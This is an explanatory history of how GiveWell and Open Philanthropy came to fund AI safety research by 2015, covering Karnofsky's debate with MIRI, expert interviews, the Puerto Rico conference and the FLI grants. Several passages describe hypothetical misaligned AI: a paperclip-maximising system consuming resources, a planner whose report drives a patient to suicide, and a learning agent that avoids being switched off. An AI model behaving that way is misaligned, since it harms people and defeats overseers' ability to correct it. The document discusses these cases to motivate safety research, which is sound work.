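# Open Philanthropy's first steps on AI risk in 2015

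## GiveWell, its new grantmaking arm and its early doubts about AI risk, 2007–2012

The Open Philanthropy Project was a joint grantmaking effort of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a private foundation. In 2015 it made its first grant on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, giving $1,186,000 to a research competition that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation, had started with a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. GiveWell's founders had first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, and for years they declined to recommend the main organisation working on it. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky had spent more time evaluating that organisation than anyone else at GiveWell. He explained his reasons at length in 2012 and later wrote about where his reasoning had gone wrong.

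### Who decided and who paid

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007. It looked for charities, mostly in international aid, with proven and cost-effective programmes that could absorb more money, and it told donors where to give. It did not have large sums of its own. Those came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By 2013 Tuna was an active partner in the research, and Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, expected Good Ventures to pay for most of the resulting grants.

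The joint project began as GiveWell Labs, which GiveWell announced in September 2011. In August 2014 the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project. They wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the work was growing very different from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities. The new name was only a brand, and everyone working under it was still on the staff of GiveWell or Good Ventures. The project became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025.

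### From measured results to judgment calls

GiveWell became known for asking charities for evidence that their programmes worked. Its move towards causes where nobody can produce such evidence started with two practical complaints about that method, which Karnofsky (2011) described in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*. GiveWell had fixed its fields of interest in advance, and it could recommend only groups able to use almost any amount of money, because it could not tell a charity how much a recommendation would bring. Labs would drop both limits. It would consider any project in any sector, and donors had committed at least $1 million before anyone had chosen what to fund. Labs would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time.

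Large donors accounted for a disproportionate share of the money GiveWell moved, and those giving more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, which a list of charities could not offer them. Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, added that the choice of field might matter more than anything else a donor decides, so it was dangerous to guess at a field and stick with it. By 2013 he and his colleagues were comparing causes instead of charities. They thought this was unusual because, as GiveWell saw it, philanthropists at the big foundations chose their causes "from the heart", with no systematic review.

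The comparison used three criteria. Importance is how much is at stake, which Coefficient Giving (2025) defines as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Crowdedness is how much others are already doing about the problem (a cause with little crowdedness is "neglected"). Tractability is how much philanthropic money can help. Cancer and tuberculosis show that crowdedness is not always proportional to importance. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis, by Coefficient Giving's figures, but draws about 100 times as much research funding ($80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death.

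None of the criteria required a trial or a count of lives saved, so global catastrophic risks could qualify. Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014) used that term for risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course, with extinction as the extreme case. These risks seemed both important and uncrowded. GiveWell (2014) found only a few small organisations working on the subject as a whole, with budgets totalling a few million dollars a year. The risks seemed less tractable, because catastrophes of this size are so rare that people have little experience of preventing them, and a funder would struggle to know whether its money had made any difference. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that importance and uncrowdedness outweighed the weakness on tractability.

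That was a large concession for an organisation with GiveWell's history, and its staff knew it. Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that comparing causes required "deep judgment calls" on which colleagues might never agree, and that he would not delay promising work to wait for a formal framework. Doing the research in stages provided what discipline there was. In Open Philanthropy's early plans, a shallow investigation of a cause took about 20 hours and a deep one about three months. The shallow investigation covered the problem, the possible remedies and the other funders, so that staff could decide whether the cause deserved more study. Karnofsky's rule for these studies was to look for whatever was most likely to change his mind per hour spent.

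### The worry about misaligned AI

The basic worry is that people may build a machine much more capable than themselves and give it the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A company gives an AI that manages a factory the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. It acts without malice and pursues exactly the goal its makers wrote down. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including the resources people need to live. Other species are already in a similar position, because their welfare depends on human decisions, which are often made without ill will. The value alignment problem is the problem of giving a powerful AI system goals that match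 what people want.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, was an early advocate of work on this problem. It was a small charity with a budget of $541,080 in 2009, and its best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI argued that a machine vastly more intelligent than humans might arrive within 20 to 100 years, and that nobody could stop it from reshaping the world to suit its goals. It believed those goals would be harmful unless someone took great care over them, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible. It therefore wanted a theory of "Friendliness", meaning goals that would be safe in such a machine, before anyone built one.

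### Karnofsky's case against MIRI

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky says he accepted from the start that very powerful AI was possible and might not share human aims. In a 2010 GiveWell post, he wrote of "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. He also wrote that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, and he held both views for several years.

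In May 2012 Karnofsky explained the second one in a long post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong, a discussion site that many of MIRI's supporters read. His GiveWell colleagues agreed that they should not recommend MIRI, but the arguments were his own.

Some of them concerned MIRI as an organisation. It had few impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky could find no record of either man agreeing with MIRI's specific views. But in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor, quoted a Google AI developer, Moshe Looks, urging others in the field to listen to Yudkowsky. MIRI's staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, though they had achieved little that would show it and set themselves few tests they could fail. Someone had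 also stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

MIRI accepted much of this criticism. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, read a draft and conceded the points about its past competence, and Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. Karnofsky thought charities generally suffer from a lack of feedback, and wanted MIRI to win endorsements or produce inventions that outsiders could recognise. Such tests would be a sensible check on MIRI's competence, but would provide little evidence about whether the danger is real.

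MIRI's supporters often told Karnofsky that his objections didn't matter, because the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. If ten billion lives are at stake, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. By this reasoning, anyone who claims a large enough stake can make their cause look better than every cause backed by evidence, however small the chance of success. Philosophers and people in MIRI's circle call this Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky rejected it, but so did Yudkowsky and other prominent people at MIRI, so his disagreement on this point was with some of MIRI's donors. MIRI itself claimed that the danger was likely enough to deserve attention without multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous stake.

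Karnofsky had three objections to that claim. First, he doubted that any theory of Friendliness would be safe to rely on. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a design and found the argument for it airtight, he put the chance that switching it on would lead to disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. Second, he thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, since specialised AI might change the world beyond recognition before general AI arrived. He didn't show how he reached either number, and admitted that he had no tight argument for the first. He cared most about the third objection.

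### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of machine. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He called such a system a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which acts. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person to read, while the agent carries out A. Nothing in the tool's program instructs it to act to maximise P, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

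He believed that nearly all existing software could run this way and that advanced AI probably would too. People could then use a very intelligent tool to examine and test goals before trusting an agent with them. If he was right, MIRI was preparing for the dangerous kind of machine and encouraging people to build it.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that the danger lies in calculating a plan and reporting it, which both a tool and an agent do. No system can examine every possible plan, so it has to search by shortcuts, and the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. People may be unable to check the plan. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, nobody can confirm unaided that the protein will fold as promised. Asking for plans that the user can understand creates another problem, because the machine then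 includes the user's reactions in its calculations. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that death is near and unavoidable. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide on hearing this, which removes the disease at no cost.

The example does not quite meet Karnofsky's definition, since his tool reports by a fixed procedure and does not choose its words for their effect. Karnofsky continued the argument in the comments, using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal general agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He suggested that one could write a program that computes AIXI's best plan, prints it and answers questions about its consequences, but contains no code for carrying it out. People would read the plan, adjust the goal and try again until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky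 replied that AIXI can maximise only some function of its own sensory input, so nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. He also doubted that a machine could explain an alien plan to people without working out how they would interpret each statement.

Given this, Karnofsky's proposal is still a hope for how AI might turn out, but not what to expect by default. Plenty of ordinary software acts without asking. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. A systems administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that people in that job usually write a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would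 also ignore a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security. This reply doesn't address people who, like the administrator, let software act on its own just to save work.

### What the experts' silence meant

The reason the tool argument mattered to Karnofsky is easy to miss in the 2012 post. Until about 2011, he had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas and had relied on other people's reactions. In his retrospective for Open Philanthropy, he recalled reasoning that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of credentialed experts understands it. MIRI did not seem to be that community, and the people who might be did not endorse it. To him, the easiest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to voice them. When friends in technical fields told him that they found the idea of a tool intuitive, he concluded that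 he had probably found the missing counterargument.

Experts' silence is evidence against a claim only if they would have been more likely to speak up if the claim were true. This is so for experts who have studied the claim and rejected it, but those who have never looked at it will be silent either way. Although Karnofsky had talked at length with MIRI's supporters and with critics he considered well informed, he had little direct evidence about whether the silent experts had studied the question, and he later gave up the inference.

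Yudkowsky's 2012 reply contained some evidence that the AI field had no settled rebuttal. To show that MIRI had not been negligent in passing over tools, he listed what prominent people in and around AI considered the obvious answer to the problem. Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, favoured machines that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. The leading textbook gave AI risk three and a half pages without proposing tools. A commenter objected that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins did expect tools, so the list was incomplete. Still, if the field had a settled rebuttal, prominent people would presumably have named the same one more often.

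Karnofsky remained open to changing his mind. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply from MIRI, and he called reducing risks to human survival a promising cause that GiveWell Labs would investigate. A year later, in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, Karnofsky (2013) listed the seven dangers that worried him most. He mentioned AI there once, alongside nuclear and biological weapons, as a technology that could make wars, terrorism and accidents worse. He did not mention machines with the wrong goals, and he thought the odds of anything on the list wiping out humanity in the next hundred years or so were "quite low".

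## The staff disagreement of 2014 and the conference of January 2015

Karnofsky's early doubts rested on a guess that computer scientists had good answers to MIRI and weren't bothering to give them. He could check this more easily after GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, because he started meeting people who worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He recalled in his retrospective for Open Philanthropy that their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's topics, or kept quiet about them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

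He also kept talking to MIRI. In October 2013 he discussed its strategy with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and two scientists at Stanford: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Steinhardt and Amodei later advised Open Philanthropy on AI.

GiveWell opened a shallow investigation of AI risk in January 2014. Its staff already knew the arguments for worrying and wanted to find out why so few computer scientists engaged with them. Karnofsky thought the inactivity might come from "justified confidence that action is not needed now", in which case a funder would have nothing useful to fund. It might instead be "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now", which would be a gap for a funder to fill.

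### Three computer scientists

GiveWell published notes from its conversations with three senior researchers. Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst, conducted all three conversations, and Steinhardt joined him for two.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he ranked very advanced AI below computer viruses and privacy disputes as a concern, and thought it probably would not be significant for the next 20 to 40 years. He saw few reasons for researchers to build an AI that threatens society, whereas criminals have obvious reasons to write better viruses. He could imagine an accident in the very long run if learning systems grew too complicated for people to understand, and thought the question deserved at least a little attention.

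Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the leading AI textbook. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he argued that the risks already needed attention. He said that a marginal improvement in an algorithm can be worth billions of dollars to a company, and he expected a race to improve and deploy AI, much like the nuclear arms race. Mitchell is right that hardly anyone wants a dangerous machine, but Russell was describing strong incentives to build a capable one, and in the value alignment problem the danger is a by-product of doing that.

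Russell also had an answer to GiveWell's main question. He thought AI researchers neglected long-term risks because science fiction and people without technical credentials had made the subject look frivolous. Some took warnings as an attack on their field, and most were busy with projects that would produce results sooner. Nobody had a technical framework for studying the problem either. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to devise one, and expected them to need a few more years to publish it and get useful results. None of his explanations was that researchers had a good counterargument. But Russell was not a neutral source, since he was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

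Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University came closest to offering a counterargument. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said he saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. He argued that learning systems run out of memory, and gave the example of CALO, an assistant program he worked on in the 2000s, which filled its disks in about a week. He also saw little economic reason to automate what people already do well. The memory argument is weak because it depends on disk size and on the problem of how machines should forget, which he said very few researchers were studying. It also addresses only how fast machines might improve, and a machine that improved slowly could still have the wrong goal. Dietterich didn't claim much authority for AI researchers on this subject. He compared them to the developers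 of jet propulsion, who were not necessarily the right people to predict whether anyone would use it to build bombers. He thought research grants would probably draw academics into safety work.

None of the three men interviewed pointed to work that had settled the question, though three interviews are too few to establish what a field believes. All three mentioned a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had convened in 2008–09. Dietterich, who had sat on it, said it produced few concrete results.

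### Berger and Karnofsky disagree

In June 2014, before the investigation had produced a report, Berger published his order of priority among global catastrophic risks. He put biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons) first and research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) second. AI came third, and he wasn't confident that it belonged above the risks he had left out. He wrote that most academic AI researchers did not seem to see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. He kept AI on the list partly because he had never seen credible researchers publish a rigorous assessment that justified their lack of concern. He thought paying for one could be valuable even if it showed that they were right. He expected AI to receive less money than the other two causes.

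Karnofsky inserted a note into Berger's post saying he found the cause substantially more promising. He granted that expert opinion was a reason to think there was little useful preparation to do yet, but he thought the stakes were large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". He wanted well-funded, full-time efforts to work out what preparations were possible, with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and he believed no such efforts existed. He guessed that the field's inactivity did not come from justified confidence.

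Berger's argument depends on what the experts believed. In comments on the GiveWell blog, Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, questioned Berger's account of their views. He cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29 of whom had answered. The median answers were a 5% chance that machines would go from human-level to superhuman intelligence within two years, and a 10% chance that superhuman AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5% chance that human-level AI would quickly lead to catastrophe. This estimate is rough, because the product of two medians is not necessarily the median of the researchers' combined estimates. Beckstead thought it more likely to understate than overstate the risk implied by the answers, which would be true if fast transitions are more dangerous than slow ones.

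Berger trusted the AAAI panel more than a survey with a 29% response rate. He also suspected that people are reluctant to give odds as long as 1,000 to 1, even for things they consider very unlikely. But he found it plausible that most credible researchers would put the risk above 0.1%, and he accepted that his summary of their views was compatible with probabilities high enough to warrant concern. This removes much of the reason to rank AI low out of deference to those researchers.

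In a passage that Open Philanthropy later quoted, the panel's members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Dietterich also doubted. But they thought more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, so a funder who deferred to them would have paid for some of that research.

Berger and Beckstead agreed that AI researchers saw little to do about a catastrophe from advanced AI, which is also a problem for Karnofsky's argument. His note comes close to the Pascal's Mugging that he had rejected two years earlier, though he would have denied it. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, published in January 2014, records a discussion that had helped convince him that MIRI's staff expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%.

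Those are probabilities of the danger, but Karnofsky's argument also depends on the probability that money spent now would reduce it. If seven billion people face a 0.5% risk, a programme that cut the risk by one part in a thousand would save 35,000 lives in expectation, and one that cut it by one part in a billion would save almost none. Nobody in 2014 could say which reduction was closer to the truth. The note makes a better case for finding out how much spending would help than for spending heavily, and Berger's proposed assessment would have served much the same purpose. The two men disagreed more about how large the cause might become than about what to pay for first.

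### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it received much praise, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky got the impression from friends in machine learning that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

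Karnofsky later called this the most dramatic change in his view of the experts' silence. The inference is reasonable, because people with a strong rebuttal would have had good reason to use it against a widely read book, and they would already have known the book's arguments. The critics he read did not persuade him, and he saw none of them use the distinction between tools and agents, which he had assumed was the missing counterargument.

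His evidence was thinner than this account suggests, because much of it reached him through friends and he had to judge the critics himself. Something like the tool argument had also come up in GiveWell's own interviews, where Dietterich said that most AI research aimed at specific tools, and that factories may do better with machines with fixed goals than with machines that think for themselves.

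Karnofsky had a more direct reason to doubt the tool argument. He had been learning about deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. With reinforcement learning, an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. Both methods also make it hard to see how a system reaches its decisions, whereas the tool he had described was supposed to show its user how it reached them.

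He also listed some influences that had little to do with AI. MIRI had become better run, and he had warmed to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as possible, many of whom took AI risk seriously. He shared a house with Beckstead, but thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

### The conference and the open letter

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was planning a conference on the subject. Steinhardt and Open Philanthropy staff member Howie Lempel attended on its behalf. The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Mitchell and Russell gave talks and Dietterich joined a panel on law and ethics. Bostrom and Musk spoke at a three-hour session on whether an intelligence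 explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

The people Karnofsky had once imagined as silently rejecting MIRI's ideas were willing to spend an afternoon discussing them. Their conclusions are harder to know because FLI admitted no reporters and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so outsiders cannot check the reports Karnofsky relied on. The participants were also not a random sample of the field.

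FLI's open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and over 11,000 people have now signed. The letter's text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. Those worries appear in an attached list of research priorities, which also covers economics, law and computer security. The letter was broad enough that both Mitchell and Yudkowsky could sign it. All three of GiveWell's interviewees signed, as did Steinhardt.

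Several signatories made clear that they were not endorsing Bostrom. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who had helped organise the conference, told Popular Science for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* that the letter was meant partly to calm public hysteria. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction as an inaccurate picture of the risks. In a statement from Oregon State University, he welcomed the "long-overdue attention" to AI safety but said the real risks might be less dramatic than some people imagined.

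Karnofsky knew that the letter was broad and did not take it as clear support for *Superintelligence*. But from the letter and everything else he had heard, he concluded that he had been wrong to guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy went further, arguing that the letter was a reason for concern whether or not the signatories accepted the worry about losing control of AI. If they did, their support was a reason to take the worry more seriously. If they did not, signing without a public disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, so people in a strong position to examine the danger might be failing to do so.

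On this reasoning, a signature supports the concern whatever the signatory meant by it. Evidence can make a claim more likely only if its absence would have made the claim less likely, so there must be a possible response that would have counted against the concern. Researchers could have given such a response by refusing to sign and explaining why, or by publishing the assessment Berger wanted and finding the danger negligible. The flaw is in the second half of the argument. Learning that experts have not studied a danger removes a reason to doubt it but gives no new reason to believe in it, and is better evidence that the subject is neglected.

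Dietterich doesn't fit either half. He had thought about runaway self-improvement, told GiveWell in 2014 why he doubted it, and repeated his doubts in public. His reasons were brief and did not address the problem of wrong goals, so they were not the powerful rebuttal Karnofsky had once expected. But Open Philanthropy could not reasonably treat his signature as a sign that he had never considered the question.

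### Musk's gift and the ranking of March 2015

On 15 January, four days after the letter, FLI announced that Musk was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. In the announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk gave the letter as his reason: prominent people in the field had called safety important, and he agreed with them. His gift was therefore not independent evidence of the danger. It mattered to Open Philanthropy mainly because it might have filled the funding gap.

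Karnofsky says that by early 2015 he believed the value alignment problem was a real risk, but was unsure whether it was still a good cause for a funder, because whatever had convinced him might have convinced other donors too. In GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015), published that March, the staff called the conference a "major update" and AI a highly important cause, but they could not tell how crowded the cause had become.

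They ranked biosecurity first. Biological threats seemed to them the most likely source of a massive disruption to civilisation, with the possible exception of AI, and they were fairly convinced that money could improve preparedness. They put AI in a second tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that can damage power grids) and projects that address several risks at once.

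Open Philanthropy was looking for useful projects that nobody else would fund, so Musk's $10 million gift raised doubts about AI as a cause, even though the American government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. Biosecurity had many such projects and few philanthropists. AI safety had few researchers, and its two main institutes, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each spent only about $1 million a year. Musk's gift could have paid for both for about five years.

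The staff also changed their goals. In 2014 they had hoped to commit to a few causes, each probably with $5–30 million a year and a staff member spending much of their time on it. Now they kept a longer list of causes and looked for a "big bet" in any of them, meaning a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire. They wanted to be in the late stages of making at least one big bet within six months, and thought their chances were moderate. Their first choice was to hire someone for biosecurity. They did not think AI needed a specialist yet, and planned to stay in close touch with FLI to see what it funded and what gaps remained. They were still open to smaller grants after a relatively light investigation, but these were not the main goal.

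## The grant to the Future of Life Institute and what it achieved

FLI's grants competition was already under way when Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in March 2015 that they would stay in close touch with FLI. Howie Lempel, the programme officer for global catastrophic risks, followed the competition to the end because he wanted to know whether FLI would have to turn down good proposals for lack of money.

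### The competition, January to July 2015

FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January, a week after announcing Musk's gift. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million of the $10 million. Small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and a new research centre on AI policy could receive up to $1.5 million. Projects had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI wanted projects that government agencies and companies would be unlikely to support. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) warned applicants that it would reject existing research relabelled to fit the theme, a practice it called "fishing for money".

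Applicants sent short summaries by 1 March. Nearly 300 applied, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their combined requests at $105 million. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, and that they concluded $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. It also reports that in about May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to recommend at least $1 million, so that FLI could plan the second round.

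Finalists wrote full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed them confidentially, and a panel met in late June to make the final decisions. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended and focused on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of its grant. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July.

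Open Philanthropy gave the grant mainly to build the field of AI safety research. GiveWell described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Its staff thought it was too early to know which lines of research would matter, so they wanted people from different backgrounds to try different ones. They also feared that talented applicants might lose interest in the subject if FLI rejected them.

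### The totals and the rule on Musk's money

FLI has published several totals for the competition. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced awards of "about $7 million". The annual report for 2015 gives $7.1 million, though the 37 amounts it lists add up to $6,704,830. FLI's current page on the competition, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

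The $7.1 million is close to the money available, which was $6 million from Musk and $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy. If all of Open Philanthropy's grant went to the listed projects, Musk's share was about $5.5 million, and nearly $0.5 million of his $6 million went to none of them. The fall to $6.5 million may be due to FLI's yearly reviews, when FLI expected to reduce or end some grants.

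A condition on Musk's gift probably explains much of the unused money. FLI had to spend the $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. But applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, generally in equal yearly amounts, and a one-year project uses only first-year money. Suppose $0.3 million of the first year's money goes to one-year projects and the other $1.7 million goes to three-year projects. The three-year projects need another $1.7 million in each of the next two years, which leaves $0.3 million unused in each of those years. FLI then awards $5.4 million in total instead of $6 million.

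Open Philanthropy could pay for short projects without causing this problem. In the example, if it paid the $0.3 million for the one-year projects, FLI could commit all of Musk's $2 million a year to three-year projects. Total grants would rise from $5.4 million to $6.3 million, so Open Philanthropy's $0.3 million would increase the total by $0.9 million. The gain would be smaller if FLI could have kept the unspent money for a later competition, as it planned to do with the other $4 million of Musk's gift.

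Lempel could get some of the same benefit without spending anything by asking applicants to spread a one- or two-year budget over a longer period, and many agreed. In the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff estimated that about ten projects would probably have lost some value without his work on their budgets.

### What the money paid for

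The largest award, $1.5 million or more than a fifth of the total, went to Nick Bostrom for a policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* that the centre would study the long-term effects of AI, the strategic implications of systems that exceed human abilities, and possible policy responses.

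The other grants were much smaller and covered a wide range of subjects. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study how people could keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 for work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, who had told GiveWell in 2014 that he doubted runaway self-improvement, received $200,000 to develop systems that notice when they face something their designers did not anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

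MIRI, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012, won $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein. One aim was to build simple mathematical models of a machine that does not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. MIRI also won $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on forecasting. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this would pay for another year of work and, together with a smaller grant, was enough for one part-time researcher.

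Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest grant for a single project, to work on value alignment. One paper from the project, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016), deals with how a machine can infer what a person wants by watching them. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person is acting as efficiently as possible, but the paper showed that efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach. It described a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what earns it, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

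In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. Suppose the robot began by treating all values of θ as equally likely and assumes the human chose the most valuable items. It then estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the two items are worth 1.00. A robot that expects to learn from this choice can infer that the human is almost indifferent, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round, and the pair gain about 4 overall.

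This is a real result on the problem that worried Open Philanthropy, though in a very simple setting. The human in the game knows exactly what they want, and the best strategy assumes the two players can coordinate perfectly beforehand. Open Philanthropy later funded Russell directly, granting $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre at Berkeley.

Bostrom's grant also led to technical work, including *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, which the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists under the grant. A machine that learns from rewards might learn to avoid being switched off if interruptions reduce its reward. Armstrong and Orseau developed a way to stop interruptions from influencing what the machine learns. The collaboration included Google DeepMind, so in this case the competition did reach the mainstream researchers whom Open Philanthropy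 wanted to involve.

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grantees by the end of 2016, and its *2017 Annual Report* (2018) adds 33 for 2017. These counts are a weak measure of progress on safety. Another paper under Russell's grant introduced a shortcut that lets artificial agents look further ahead when they plan, which sounds closer to making AI more capable than to making it safer. By 2017, despite FLI's rule against "fishing for money", Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers might describe a project as safety work and then do what they would have done anyway.

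### Problems with the process

FLI was helping Open Philanthropy find good research while also asking it for money, so it had reason to point out weaknesses in the proposals but also to make the proposals look good. Before the second round, FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had. Because FLI had given them every proposal, Open Philanthropy's staff could check this estimate. They thought the proposals were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. Even with this access, they felt that FLI had not always drawn their attention to problems.

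The schedule was also tight. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible, and others did not know whether to negotiate with their universities over FLI's 15% limit on overhead costs. FLI then told the finalists by email that smaller budgets would improve their chances. It expected a much higher success rate at $250,000 than at $500,000, and another significant rise at $100,000. Some applicants considered withdrawing, since they would have to write a long proposal for a modest sum.

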